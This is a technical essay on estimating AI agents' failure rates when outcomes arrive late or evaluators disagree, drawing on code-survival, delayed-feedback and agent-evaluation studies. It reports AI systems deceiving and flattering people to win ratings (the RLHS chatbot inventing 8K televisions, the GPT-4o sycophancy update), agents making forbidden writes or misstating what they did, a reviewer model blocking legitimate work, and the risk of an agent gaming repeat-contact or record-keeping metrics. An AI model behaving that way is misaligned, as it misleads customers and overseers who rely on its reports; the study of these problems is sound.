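*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026) casts doubt on how much such figures depend on the code. The study measured the survival of 644,177 lines from 215 projects in different ways. Half of its 88 analyses cover the coding agent Devin, and half cover four agents that work under closer human supervision, mainly GitHub Copilot. All the code dates from late December 2024 to July 2025, so the results describe older agents.

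For Devin, reasonable choices lead to opposite conclusions. These are some of its hazard ratios against human code from all the projects:

| What the researchers counted | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Each line once | 0.90 |
| Each pull request once | 1.19 |
| Each block of consecutive lines once | 1.56 |
| Each line once, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 |
| Each line once, only pull requests followed for at least eight months | 1.70 |

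One pull request explains much of the spread. Developers modified only 5% of the 36,537 lines it added, which make up 42% of all Devin's lines in the data. It makes Devin's code look durable if each line counts equally, but has little effect if each pull request counts equally.

The result in the last row changed because the sample contained different code, not because longer follow-up exposed problems that a shorter study missed. Requiring eight months of follow-up removed about a third of Devin's pull requests, including the huge one, because Devin had made them too recently. When Rahman and colleagues kept the remaining pull requests but cut their follow-up to five months, the hazard ratio was still 1.72. A shop that lengthens its waiting window and reports only mature labels will also drop its latest actions. If those were holiday returns, its failure rate may change for reasons unrelated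 to waiting.

The second difficulty is estimating uncertainty, because a single cleanup can modify thousands of lines in one project, which makes those lines closer to one observation than to thousands. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project being modified together, only 3 did, no more than chance would produce. None of the 22 analyses that compared code within the same project found a difference. But only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so these analyses could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more, and they aren't evidence that Devin's code lasts as well as human code.

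Developers modified the supervised agents' code later than human code in 42 of 44 estimates, although the difference was statistically clear in only 24.

Xia and Miller avoided both statistical mistakes by comparing code within projects and accounting for linked outcomes. Their finding about bug fixes is weaker because it depends on how they identified a fix. Rahman and colleagues repeated that analysis on their own data. Agents' code received corrective changes at 0.68 times the human rate when simple keyword rules identified the fixes, and at 1.37 times when language models did. Neither difference was statistically clear. Xia and Miller's own classifier matched human labels much better than those keyword rules, though the check covered only 100 changes. The higher repair rate they found for agent code is plausible but needs confirmation. It is closer to the result from the language models,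 which were better judges than the keyword rules.

### "Later modified" is a poor failure label

Most modifications to merged code aren't repairs, so an automatic rule that labels a change a failure whenever someone modifies it within the window would wrongly count many working changes as failures. In Rahman and colleagues' data, developers modified 20% to 25% of lines, depending on who had written them, during a follow-up of at least five months. After correction for classification errors, about a quarter of the changes that modified those lines were bug fixes, for both agent and human code. The others mostly added features or improved code that already worked.

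In 19% of the cases where someone edited a line, only the spacing changed. One change reformatted 128 of Devin's lines to pass a project's formatting check. Its description began with "fix", so keyword rules classed it as a repair. A trust score based on those rules would have recorded a failure, even though only the formatting had changed.

A tool that tracks lines can also report modifications that never happened. If it looks for a line at its old line number, inserting new lines above it makes the line seem to have changed. In a manual check, only 36% of the modifications reported by a tool that worked this way were real, compared with 99% for a tool that followed each line as it moved.

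An unchanged line of code doesn't prove success either, because it may contain a bug that nobody has found or be part of code that nobody uses.

A later modification is still a useful reason to review the agent's original action. The operator can have a language model read the modification and classify its purpose. Rahman and colleagues had three models classify 5,303 changes for about $47. When all three agreed, their label matched a human's 86% of the time, but a two-to-one majority matched only 54% of the time, so a person should read the split cases. If the modification repaired a defect that the agent introduced, the original action is relabeled a failure. Otherwise its label stays the same. The label should apply to the whole merged change, since that is the action the agent took. If each line had its own label, one bad change of 500 lines would count as 500 failures.

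The same caution applies to refunds. A customer returns a coat, receives her money and then decides to keep it, so a member of staff reverses the refund. The payment record shows a correction, but the agent did nothing wrong.

### When approval comes before the consequences

A maintainer who merges a change approves it before anyone knows how it will behave in use. Similarly, a customer who gives the refund agent five stars at the end of a chat is rating it before the outcome is known. Such ratings arrive within minutes, which makes them tempting to use instead of waiting.

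In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model learns from immediate ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, rewards answers that people rate highly. But a person who rates advice before acting on it has to predict the outcome, and the advice itself influences that prediction. A chatbot can therefore get a better rating by raising false hopes.

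The researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the chosen television had the resolution the shopper needed. Language models played the shoppers and the raters during training. In one example, the first version claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the second correctly said none of the options had it.

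Two hundred people then used the chatbots, 100 per version. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
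| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

(The benefit is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirements and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The regret rate reflects buyers' choices to return the item.)

Ratings given before the outcome could not be used to distinguish a chatbot that misled its customers from one that served them well. This was a staged task with small models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a real shop, but the mechanism probably does. Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings tracked how well shoppers fared with the second chatbot, but found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained to maximize those ratings. Ratings are thus likely to become less informative once an agent's training depends on them. If the refund agent learned from five-star chats, it could get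 five stars by promising "your money is on its way" whether or not that was true.

Simulating the outcome might also help a shop judge refunds sooner. Before labeling the action, a reviewer could see what the customer's next bank statement should look like and notice that the refund will arrive as store credit when the customer expected cash. But a simulation can't show whether a particular payment bounced, so the label remains provisional until there is evidence of what happened.

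OpenAI ran into the problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well on automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' reactions. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model's behavior was a problem, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version.

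The training of the new version had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so users' approval entered the process twice. OpenAI believes this probably amplified the flattery, although several other changes may have contributed. In its first statement, which the blogger Willison (2025) quoted at the time, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since said it will block a release over its testers' doubts even when users' reactions look good.

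*Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly found that users of the chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them in ways they might later regret. The researchers add that some people may really want to defer to an AI, in which case their approval would not be a mistake.

Bad ratings should count for more than good ones. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so when a customer gives one, the shop should check the refund at once. After a thumbs-up, the shop should keep the label pending until the window closes, because a customer who is still waiting for the money can't know whether it will arrive.

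## Estimating the failure rate before all the outcomes are in

A shop that waits 30 days before counting a refund as a success learns in July how its agent did in June. It can estimate the failure rate much sooner by correcting for complaints that haven't arrived yet. Most such methods come from online advertising, where the late event is a purchase rather than a complaint.

Many advertisers pay only when someone who clicked on their ad buys something, so the company that shows the ads has to predict how likely each click is to lead to a purchase. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports the delays between click and purchase in data from the advertising company Criteo. Of the purchases that came within 30 days, 42% came in the first half hour, 61% in the first day and 81% in the first week. If the company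 counts every recent click without a purchase as a lost sale, its predictions will be too low. The shop makes the same mistake when it counts last week's refunds as successes because nobody has complained. Researchers call this problem *delayed feedback*.

### Chapelle's model

In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, Olivier Chapelle (2014) proposed jointly estimating whether an event will ever happen and how long it takes if it does. For the refund agent, let $p$ be the probability that an action is a failure, and suppose for now that someone eventually reports every failure. Suppose also that the reporting delays follow an exponential distribution with rate $k$ per day, so the average delay is $1/k$ days. After $a$ days, the share of failures still unreported is $\exp(-ka)$.

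An action that has drawn no report after $a$ days is either a success, which has probability $1-p$, or a failure whose report is still to come, which has probability $p\exp(-ka)$. The chance that it is a failure is therefore

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{no report after } a \text{ days}) = \frac{p\exp(-ka)}{1-p+p\exp(-ka)}.$$

With $p$ at 4% and an average delay of ten days ($k = 0.1$), this gives:

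| Age of the actions | Failures reported so far, per 1,000 actions | Chance that an action with no report is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 3.6% |
| 7 days | 20 | 2.0% |
| 14 days | 30 | 1.0% |
| 30 days | 38 | 0.2% |

After a week, only 2.0% of the actions have a reported failure, and each of the others still has a 2.0% chance of being one. (Since customers never report half of this agent's failures, the true chance stays at about 2% however long the shop waits.)

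To estimate the failure rate itself, the shop can divide the number of reports by the number it would expect if every action were a failure:

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{reports so far}}{\sum_i \left[1-\exp(-ka_i)\right]},$$

where $a_i$ is the age of action $i$. Last week's 1,000 actions are between zero and seven days old, and on average 28% of the reports about their failures have arrived. That makes about 11 reports. Dividing 11 by 1,000 gives a failure rate of 1.1%, while dividing it by 281 gives 3.9%, which is nearly right.

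The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy. Eleven reports are compatible with any failure rate from about 2% to 7%. If the shop knew about all 40 failures, the range would be about 3% to 5%.

When the shop doesn't know the average delay, it can estimate $p$ and $k$ from the same records by maximizing the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model. A failure reported after $d$ days contributes a factor of $p\,k\exp(-kd)$ to the likelihood, and an action with no report contributes a factor of $1-p+p\exp(-ka)$. The best estimates are the values of $p$ and $k$ that maximize the product of these factors.

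*A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) finds such values with expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and re-estimating the model. Suppose 1,000 actions are exactly a week old, 20 of them have been reported as failures, and the average delay is kept at ten days. Starting from a guess of $p = 2\%$, the formula gives each of the other 980 actions a 1.0% chance of being a failure, which adds about 10 failures to the 20 known ones and raises the next guess to 3.0%. Further rounds give 3.5% and 3.7%, and the guesses settle at 4.0%.

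In Chapelle's full model, $p$ and $k$ vary with the details of each click. A shop could similarly estimate a separate failure rate and delay for large refunds.

### Delays that don't follow the curve

Real delays are often not exponential. At Criteo, 42% of purchases came within half an hour, but only 56% came within 12 hours. If the delays were exponential, the first figure would imply that practically all purchases came within 12 hours. Yoshikawa and Imai replaced the exponential curve with a flexible one estimated from the data, and their model predicted real purchases better than Chapelle's did.

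The formula for the chance of failure works with any delay curve if the shop replaces $\exp(-ka)$ with the share of failures in its own records that were still unreported at age $a$. In the earlier example, where 70% of complaints come the next day and 30% on day 31, a 30-day-old action with no report has a 1.2% chance of being a failure. That is six times the chance the exponential model gives for the same average delay.

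Chapelle's model can also be hard to fit. When Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) fitted it to Criteo's data in *Display advertising*, the calculation often failed to converge, especially in the first two weeks. In simulations, the model did badly when the event was rare and the delay was long. The rarest event they simulated had a probability of 10%, and the longest average delay was seven days. The refund agent's failures are rarer than that and take longer to be reported.

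Their own method starts from the estimate that ignores delays and then corrects it, which in the simplest case amounts to the division above. It ran about 21 times faster on Criteo's data. Although the method assumes that delays are exponential, its bias nearly disappeared over two months when they simulated delays that weren't. But its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 88% of the time in the first month, so early estimates were less certain than they looked.

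### Training a predictor on labels that will change

The shop may also want to train a model to predict which refunds will fail, so that a person can check those first. Training requires a label for each past refund, and waiting for mature labels means training on old data. Advertising companies have the same problem, and since 2019 their researchers have developed several ways to train on recent clicks.

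One approach first records every action as a success, then adds a correction if the action turns out to have failed. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) describes using this approach at Twitter to predict clicks on video ads. The system records each ad as "not clicked" as soon as someone sees it. If the person later clicks, the system adds a second record marked "clicked" and keeps the first.

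If this method were applied to refunds, 1,000 actions with 40 failures would produce 1,040 records, 40 of them failures. The recorded failure rate is $b = 40/1{,}040$, or 3.8%, and the true rate is $b/(1-b)$, or 4%. *Importance weighting* can make the same correction during training. It weights each kind of record by its true share divided by its share in the data. Failure records get the weight $1+p$ and success records $(1-p)(1+p)$. With $p = 0.04$, the failure records have a combined weight of 41.6 out of 1,040, or 4%. Since $p$ is what the model is being trained to predict, Ktena and colleagues use its current prediction instead.

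In a week-long live test, their two corrections each brought in about 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests and about 23% more clicks than the same model without correction. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because every clicked ad was first labeled a failure in the uncorrected model's training data.

The approach relies on the number of actions staying about the same from week to week. Most of this week's reports concern actions from earlier weeks, and they stand in for the reports about this week's actions that haven't arrived yet. If the refund agent's work doubles during a holiday sale, the first week brings 2,000 new actions but only about 51 reports, so the estimated failure rate drops from 4% to 2.6% even though the agent hasn't improved.

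Yang, Li and colleagues raise this objection in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* (2020) and propose waiting a short time before assigning the first label. Later purchases enter the data as extra records, as at Twitter. Two additional models estimate how likely a click is to lead to a late purchase and how likely a click with no purchase yet is never to lead to one. These estimates determine the weights.

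On Criteo's data, the best wait was about 15 minutes, when only about 35% of the purchases had happened. Waiting more than an hour made the predictions considerably worse because the model was learning from older data. Yang and colleagues measured the gain by comparing how well models ranked buyers above non-buyers. Their method closed 36% of the gap between an uncorrected model and an ideal one that knew every outcome immediately. On data from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, it closed 50%. In a live test, the purchase rate rose by 0.7% and the value of sales by 1.8%.

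A fifteen-minute wait would be useless for refunds because almost no complaints arrive that fast. A shop could still use a short wait with a correction, but it would have to test several waits on past data to find the best one for its own case.

Chen and colleagues object that the earlier weights treat a late purchase as a lost sale until it happens. Their method estimates the chance that each click without a purchase will still lead to one, and trains on that click partly as a purchase and partly as a lost sale. A week-old refund with no report would count as 2% failure and 98% success, as in Chapelle's model. In tests on Taobao data, the best version closed 66% of the gap between a model with no further training and the ideal one, compared with 52% for Yang and colleagues' method. It also raised the purchase rate by 2.28% in a live test.

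Another approach is to edit a model that is already trained. When a label changes, the cleanest remedy is to retrain the model with the new label, but this is slow. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions*, estimate what retraining would do. An *influence function* gives the approximate change in a model's parameters $\theta$ when some of its training examples change:

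$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sum_{j}\left[g_j(\text{old label}) - g_j(\text{new label})\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the sum covers those whose labels changed. The gradient $g_j$ shows how the error on example $j$ changes as the parameters move. The matrix $H$ shows how quickly the gradient over all the training data changes as the parameters move, so its inverse converts the difference in gradients into a change in the parameters of the right size.

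On Criteo's data, this edit closed about 85% of the gap in ranking accuracy between the uncorrected model and a retrained one. It took 14.8 seconds, about 1.1% of the original training time. The edit requires the full training data, and Ding and colleagues have not yet tested it live. It also corrects only labels that have already changed, so it can't account for complaints that arrive later.

Chapelle's model has a mixed record in these comparisons. Yang and colleagues found it worse than no correction, which they attributed to the difficulty of fitting it. Ktena and colleagues found it better than no correction on Twitter's data but worse than the importance weights. The trouble arises mainly when a large neural network has to learn a separate probability and delay for every click. A shop that wants one failure rate and has measured its delays can use the simple division instead.

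### Early indicators

The methods so far use only the reports, but a shop may also see earlier signs of trouble. For example, a customer whose refund has gone missing may ask about the order again within a day, long before she knows anything is wrong.

Suppose half of the failed actions and 5% of the successful ones lead to such a repeat contact. Then 1,000 actions will lead to 20 contacts about failures and 48 about successes. An action followed by a contact has a 29% chance of being a failure, compared with 2.1% for any other action. Labeling every action followed by a contact as a failure would be wrong 71% of the time, but the shop can still use the contacts to help estimate the failure rate.

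Statisticians call an early measure that stands in for the final one a *surrogate outcome*. The usual condition for using one is that actions with the same surrogate value must have the same chance of failure, whichever version of the agent took them. Repeat contacts don't meet this condition. Suppose a new version fails 8% of the time and customers behave as before. There will be 86 contacts per 1,000 actions, and the chance of failure will rise from 29% to 47% for actions followed by a contact and from 2.1% to 4.4% for the others. Applying the old chances would give an estimate of only 4.5%. A bank's notice that it has returned a payment comes closer to meeting the condition, because it records the failure itself.

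The shop can do better with a different assumption, that failures and successes keep drawing contacts at the same rates as before. The share of actions with a contact is then $c = 0.5p + 0.05(1-p)$, so

$$p = \frac{c-0.05}{0.45}.$$

With 86 contacts per 1,000 actions, this gives the correct 8%, a day after the actions instead of weeks later.

That assumption can fail too. Suppose the new version also writes clearer confirmations, and only 3% of customers with successful refunds now ask again. The shop will get about 68 contacts, as many as before the update, although the failure rate has doubled. The danger is greater if the agent's training rewards it for avoiding repeat contacts. Liang and colleagues found that when a chatbot was trained to maximize immediate ratings, those ratings stopped tracking how much shoppers benefited. An agent could likewise reduce contacts by reassuring customers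 whose money isn't coming. The shop should therefore check the indicator against mature labels after each update and keep it out of the agent's training.

### Choosing between agents while reports are still coming in

Delayed reports also affect which agent gets the work. Suppose the shop tries a new version of its agent alongside the old one and gradually assigns more refunds to whichever does better. *Bandit algorithms* make such choices by balancing trying uncertain options against using the one that looks best.

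When failures are reported late, a simple bandit algorithm favors the newest version of an agent. If the old version fails 4% of the time and the new one 6%, the new version will have about 60 failures in its first 1,000 actions. But if those actions all took place in its first week, customers will have reported only about 17 of the failures by the end of that week. The new version's recorded failure rate is then 1.7%, so the algorithm sends it more refunds even though it is the worse agent.

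*Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) corrects for this by estimating the eventual outcome and the delay separately, as Chapelle did. It then uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws a plausible success rate for each option and picks the option with the best one. For the new agent, the corrected estimate is 17 divided by 281, or 6%, and plausible rates range from about 3.5% to 10%. The algorithm would usually choose the old agent but sometimes try the new one.

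Yang and colleagues note that many delayed-bandit methods wait for enough feedback before they learn anything, which suits a stable setting better than a changing one. Experimenting is also riskier with refunds than with ads, because a poorly chosen agent may send a customer's money to a stranger rather than just lose a sale. The shop should therefore limit how much work an unproven version can get.

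### Where harms differ from purchases

Advertisers have every reason to record purchases, and payments leave a trace, but harms have no such record. Chapelle's model therefore estimates the rate of failures that someone will eventually report. If customers report only half of the refund agent's failures, the model will settle on a failure rate of 2%, half the true rate, and more data will only narrow the uncertainty around that figure.

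Advertising companies also have far more data. The Criteo dataset that Yang and colleagues used has 15.9 million clicks and 3.6 million purchases, and the refund agent would need more than 1,700 years to produce that many failures. The shop therefore can't estimate a separate failure rate for every kind of customer and product, but it can realistically estimate one rate and one delay curve for each of a few types of action.

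Safari and colleagues note that Chapelle's model assumes a purchase can never be undone. A complaint can be undone, for example when a customer reports a missing refund and finds it on her statement the next day. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem on Taobao, where buyers often return what they bought. Predicting in one step whether a buyer would keep the item overestimated the share of kept purchases by about 24%. Predicting the purchase and the return separately reduced the overestimate to 4%. A shop could likewise make separate estimates of how likely a customer is to complain and how likely the complaint is to prove correct.

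Luo and colleagues also found that users who returned a larger share of their purchases did so sooner, so one average delay curve would have misjudged both frequent and infrequent returners. For an agent, the link that matters most is between delay and severity. Suppose 36 of the 40 weekly failures are minor errors that customers report after 6.7 days on average, and four are serious ones that take 40 days. The overall average is still ten days. After 30 days, the simple model predicts that two failures are still unreported, which is close to the true figure of 2.3. But 1.9 of those 2.3 are serious, so an operator who took the low count as a sign that little harm remained would be mistaken.

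Delays differ between advertisers and can also change over time for the same advertiser, according to *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* by Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021). When Ding and colleagues left 14 days between the training data and the test, Chapelle's model ranked buyers less accurately than a model with no correction for delays.

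An update to the agent is harder still, because it can change both the failure rate and the delay. A new version might fail more often and also write more reassuring messages, so customers wait longer to complain. For example, the old version might fail 4% of the time, with failures reported after an average of ten days, and the new version 8% of the time, with failures reported after an average of 20 days. Two days after 1,000 actions, the old version would have received 7.3 reports on average and the new one 7.6. No statistical method can reliably tell them apart at that point. After 30 days, the averages would be 38 and 62.

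Until then, the shop can calculate the failure rate under more than one assumption about how long customers take to complain. For example, if it has received 11 reports about the new version's first 1,000 actions by the end of the week, the estimated rate would be 3.9% assuming customers complain as quickly as before, and 7.0% assuming they take twice as long. The shop shouldn't give the new version more freedom based on the lower figure alone.

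## Unclear outcomes: when evaluators disagree

Evaluators sometimes disagree about an action even when all the evidence is available. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent to cancel an annual subscription that the shop's terms don't allow her to cancel. The agent cancels it, and she thanks the agent. A language model that reads the chat records a success because the customer is satisfied, while a check of the database records a failure because the terms forbid the cancellation. The agent's trust score then depends on which evaluator the shop uses.

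### Four evaluators, one set of conversations

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured how often this happens. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, served simulated customers on 90 airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task 12 times under varying safeguards, which made 2,160 conversations. Im scored each conversation in four ways:

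- The *end-state check*, the benchmark's own scoring, compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- The *judge*, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the log of tool calls and returns pass or fail.
- The *judge with the policy* is the same model, but it also receives the company's rules.
- The *write check* compares two facts: whether the answer key calls for a change to the database (a *write*) and whether the agent made one. It uses no language model.

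When the judge assessed a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the end-state check on only 56.2% of the conversations. In almost all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that the check failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the check.

To find out which was right, two people labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They decided separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had made the right decision about writing to the database. This is how often each evaluator agreed with them, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations:

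| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Decision to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| Write check | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Judge | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Judge with the policy | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 57% | 69% | 56% |

The judge did little better than a rule that answers "yes" every time, and on policy no evaluator beat that rule.

In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a forbidden write, such as canceling a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Because its input had left out parts of long conversations, Im ran it again on full transcripts, along with two stronger OpenAI models:

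| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 0 | 2 |
| End-state check | 0 | 9 |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write, but it also marked as failures most of the conversations in which the people had found nothing wrong.

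The write check's perfect score overstates how well it works. Im counted a write as forbidden if the people judged the decision wrong and the task called for no write. The write check marks every write of that kind as a failure, so it could not have missed one. It also uses part of the answer key, which the judges never saw. The 53 conversations in which the people found any fault with the decision to write are a harder test. The write check caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the end-state check caught 40. In 25 of the 29 that the write check missed, the task called for a write, but the agent wrote the wrong content or wrote at the wrong time.

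The write check would pass a refund to the wrong customer, because the shop expects a refund and the agent makes one. It would catch a refund on an order that isn't eligible for one, and it uses almost no resources, so it is still worth having alongside other evaluators.

The two annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company. All the agents and judges came from one vendor, and newer judges may do better. GPT-5.6 Sol missed six of only eleven forbidden writes, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths. But the main results for the task and the decision to write held when Im dropped every label on which the annotators had initially disagreed.

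### Consistent but wrong

An evaluator is *consistent* if it gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same evidence, and *valid* if its verdicts are right about what it is supposed to measure. A judge that passes everything is perfectly consistent, and Im's judge nearly did, passing about 96% of the conversations. Even if it had chosen at random which ones to pass at that rate, two rounds of verdicts would have agreed about 92% of the time.

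Operators can measure a model's consistency without human labels, but consistency is a poor guide to validity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on 10 reported AI incidents. The models and experts rated the severity of harm and the risk level under the EU's AI Act for each incident, and made three other classifications. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent model, repeating its own ratings only 69% of the time on average, yet it was among the three models that agreed best with the experts about severity.

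### How far people agree

To check whether an evaluator is valid, an operator needs verdicts it can trust, which usually means a person's. But people disagree too. The standard measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_a$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree. The chance level $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same mix of labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

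Im's judge passed 96% of the conversations and the end-state check passed 53%, so random verdicts would have agreed on about 53%. Since the two actually agreed on 56.2%, their kappa is only about 0.07. The two human annotators did much better:

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 84% | 0.69 |
| Decision to write | 75% | 0.48 |
| Policy, first round | 65% | 0.32 |
| Policy, second round | 74% | 0.31 |

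Between the two rounds of labeling policy compliance, the annotators met and decided to judge by how things stood at the end of the conversation, so a mistake the agent had corrected no longer counted. They then agreed more often, but kappa did not rise, because both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 49% to 63%.

For the same reason, kappa can be misleading for an agent that rarely fails. Suppose two reviewers each judge 95% of refunds correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be 0.81 if half the refunds were failures, but 0.40 if only 4% were, although the reviewers are just as accurate. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) raises this objection and adds that two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing. Kappa alone therefore doesn't prove whether labels are right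 or wrong.

Agreement also depends on the question. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts judged whether web agents had achieved their goals. On a subset that two experts labeled, they agreed 89% of the time. MIT's experts judged how serious a harm was, and their weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.31. An operator should know how often two people agree on a question before rejecting an automatic evaluator for disagreeing with one of them.

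### Judges in other settings

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts at web tasks by four agents and compared 12 language-model judges with experts. No judge had a *precision* above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts that each judge marked as successes were failures. The benchmarks' fixed rules were more precise, at 84%, but identified only 56% of the real successes. One rule rejected a correct answer because the agent replied in a full sentence instead of giving only the name of a national park.

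A trust score based on those judges would usually overrate an agent, while one based on those rules would underrate it. The choice could also change which agent looks better. On one benchmark, the model Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o under the fixed rules, but the experts scored GPT-4o nine percentage points higher.

The judges often accepted the agent's own account as true. One agent opened the wrong product page and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. Confident closing messages mislead judges in the same way. The models in this study date from early 2025 or earlier.

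MIT's results are more encouraging. Four of the eight models initially agreed with the experts on the EU risk level less often than chance would predict. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts at least as much as the two experts had agreed with each other on all five classifications. However, the researchers had developed the clarifications on the same 10 incidents they used for this comparison. They also compared the models with a consensus the experts had reached through discussion, which is probably easier to match than one expert's first reading. Still, unclear definitions evidently caused some of the disagreement, and rewriting them costs less than buying a better judge.

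### Separate questions and an "undetermined" label

Evaluators sometimes disagree only because they have to combine several answers into one verdict. Under Im's labeling rules, an agent that confirms a request correctly but applies it to the wrong item has followed the policy but failed the task. Two evaluators could agree on all of this and still give different verdicts. If the shop records the result and the procedure separately, as in the record for the early coat refund, this disagreement disappears. Separate records don't help when one part is itself vague, as the annotators' trouble with policy compliance shows.

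Evaluators that can't label an outcome *undetermined* have to guess when the evidence is inconclusive. One safeguard Im tested was a language model that reviewed each write before the agent made it, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, an order's status appeared at character 950 of a message. The reviewing model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation of the status, and the system then ended the conversation. A model that could answer "undetermined" might have prompted the system to fetch the missing record.

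The shop shouldn't leave undetermined actions out of its failure rate. If 1,000 actions include 30 known failures and 20 undetermined outcomes, the true rate is between 3% and 5%. Dropping the 20 gives 3.1%, which is accurate only if unclear cases fail as often as clear ones. That is doubtful because an agent that makes a mistake may also leave a confusing record.

The "undetermined" label can also be abused. If undetermined actions never lower an agent's trust score, an agent that keeps poor records will look better than one that documents its failures. The shop should therefore track the share of undetermined outcomes and investigate when it rises. Evaluators may also avoid the label. Im's annotators were free to leave any of 80 disagreements unresolved, but they settled them all.

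### Probabilities instead of verdicts

An evaluator can also report how likely an action is to be a failure. Ten refunds that each have a 30% chance of being failures add three expected failures to the count, whereas yes-or-no labels would probably add none. This works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of the actions given a 30% chance are failures. The shop needs verified outcomes to check that.

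The share of evaluators that vote "failure" is not a calibrated probability that the action failed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The models were wrong 9% of the time when all nine agreed, and their most common answer was wrong 37% of the time when they split. A measure of uncertainty based only on how votes split can't detect unanimous errors because, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out, it is zero for every unanimous panel, right or wrong.

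### Estimating each evaluator's error rates

Votes from more accurate evaluators should count for more. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. They developed the method for patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record it differently.

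The method uses how often each pair of evaluators agrees. Suppose evaluators A, B and C judge many refunds. Each is better than guessing and as accurate on failures as on successes, and they make their mistakes independently. A and B agree on 74% of the refunds, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%.

Let an evaluator's skill be $c = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. For any pair, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of their skills:

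$$c_A c_B = 0.48, \qquad c_A c_C = 0.32, \qquad c_B c_C = 0.24.$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

$$c_A^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64,$$

so $c_A = 0.8$ and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, although nobody has verified a single refund.

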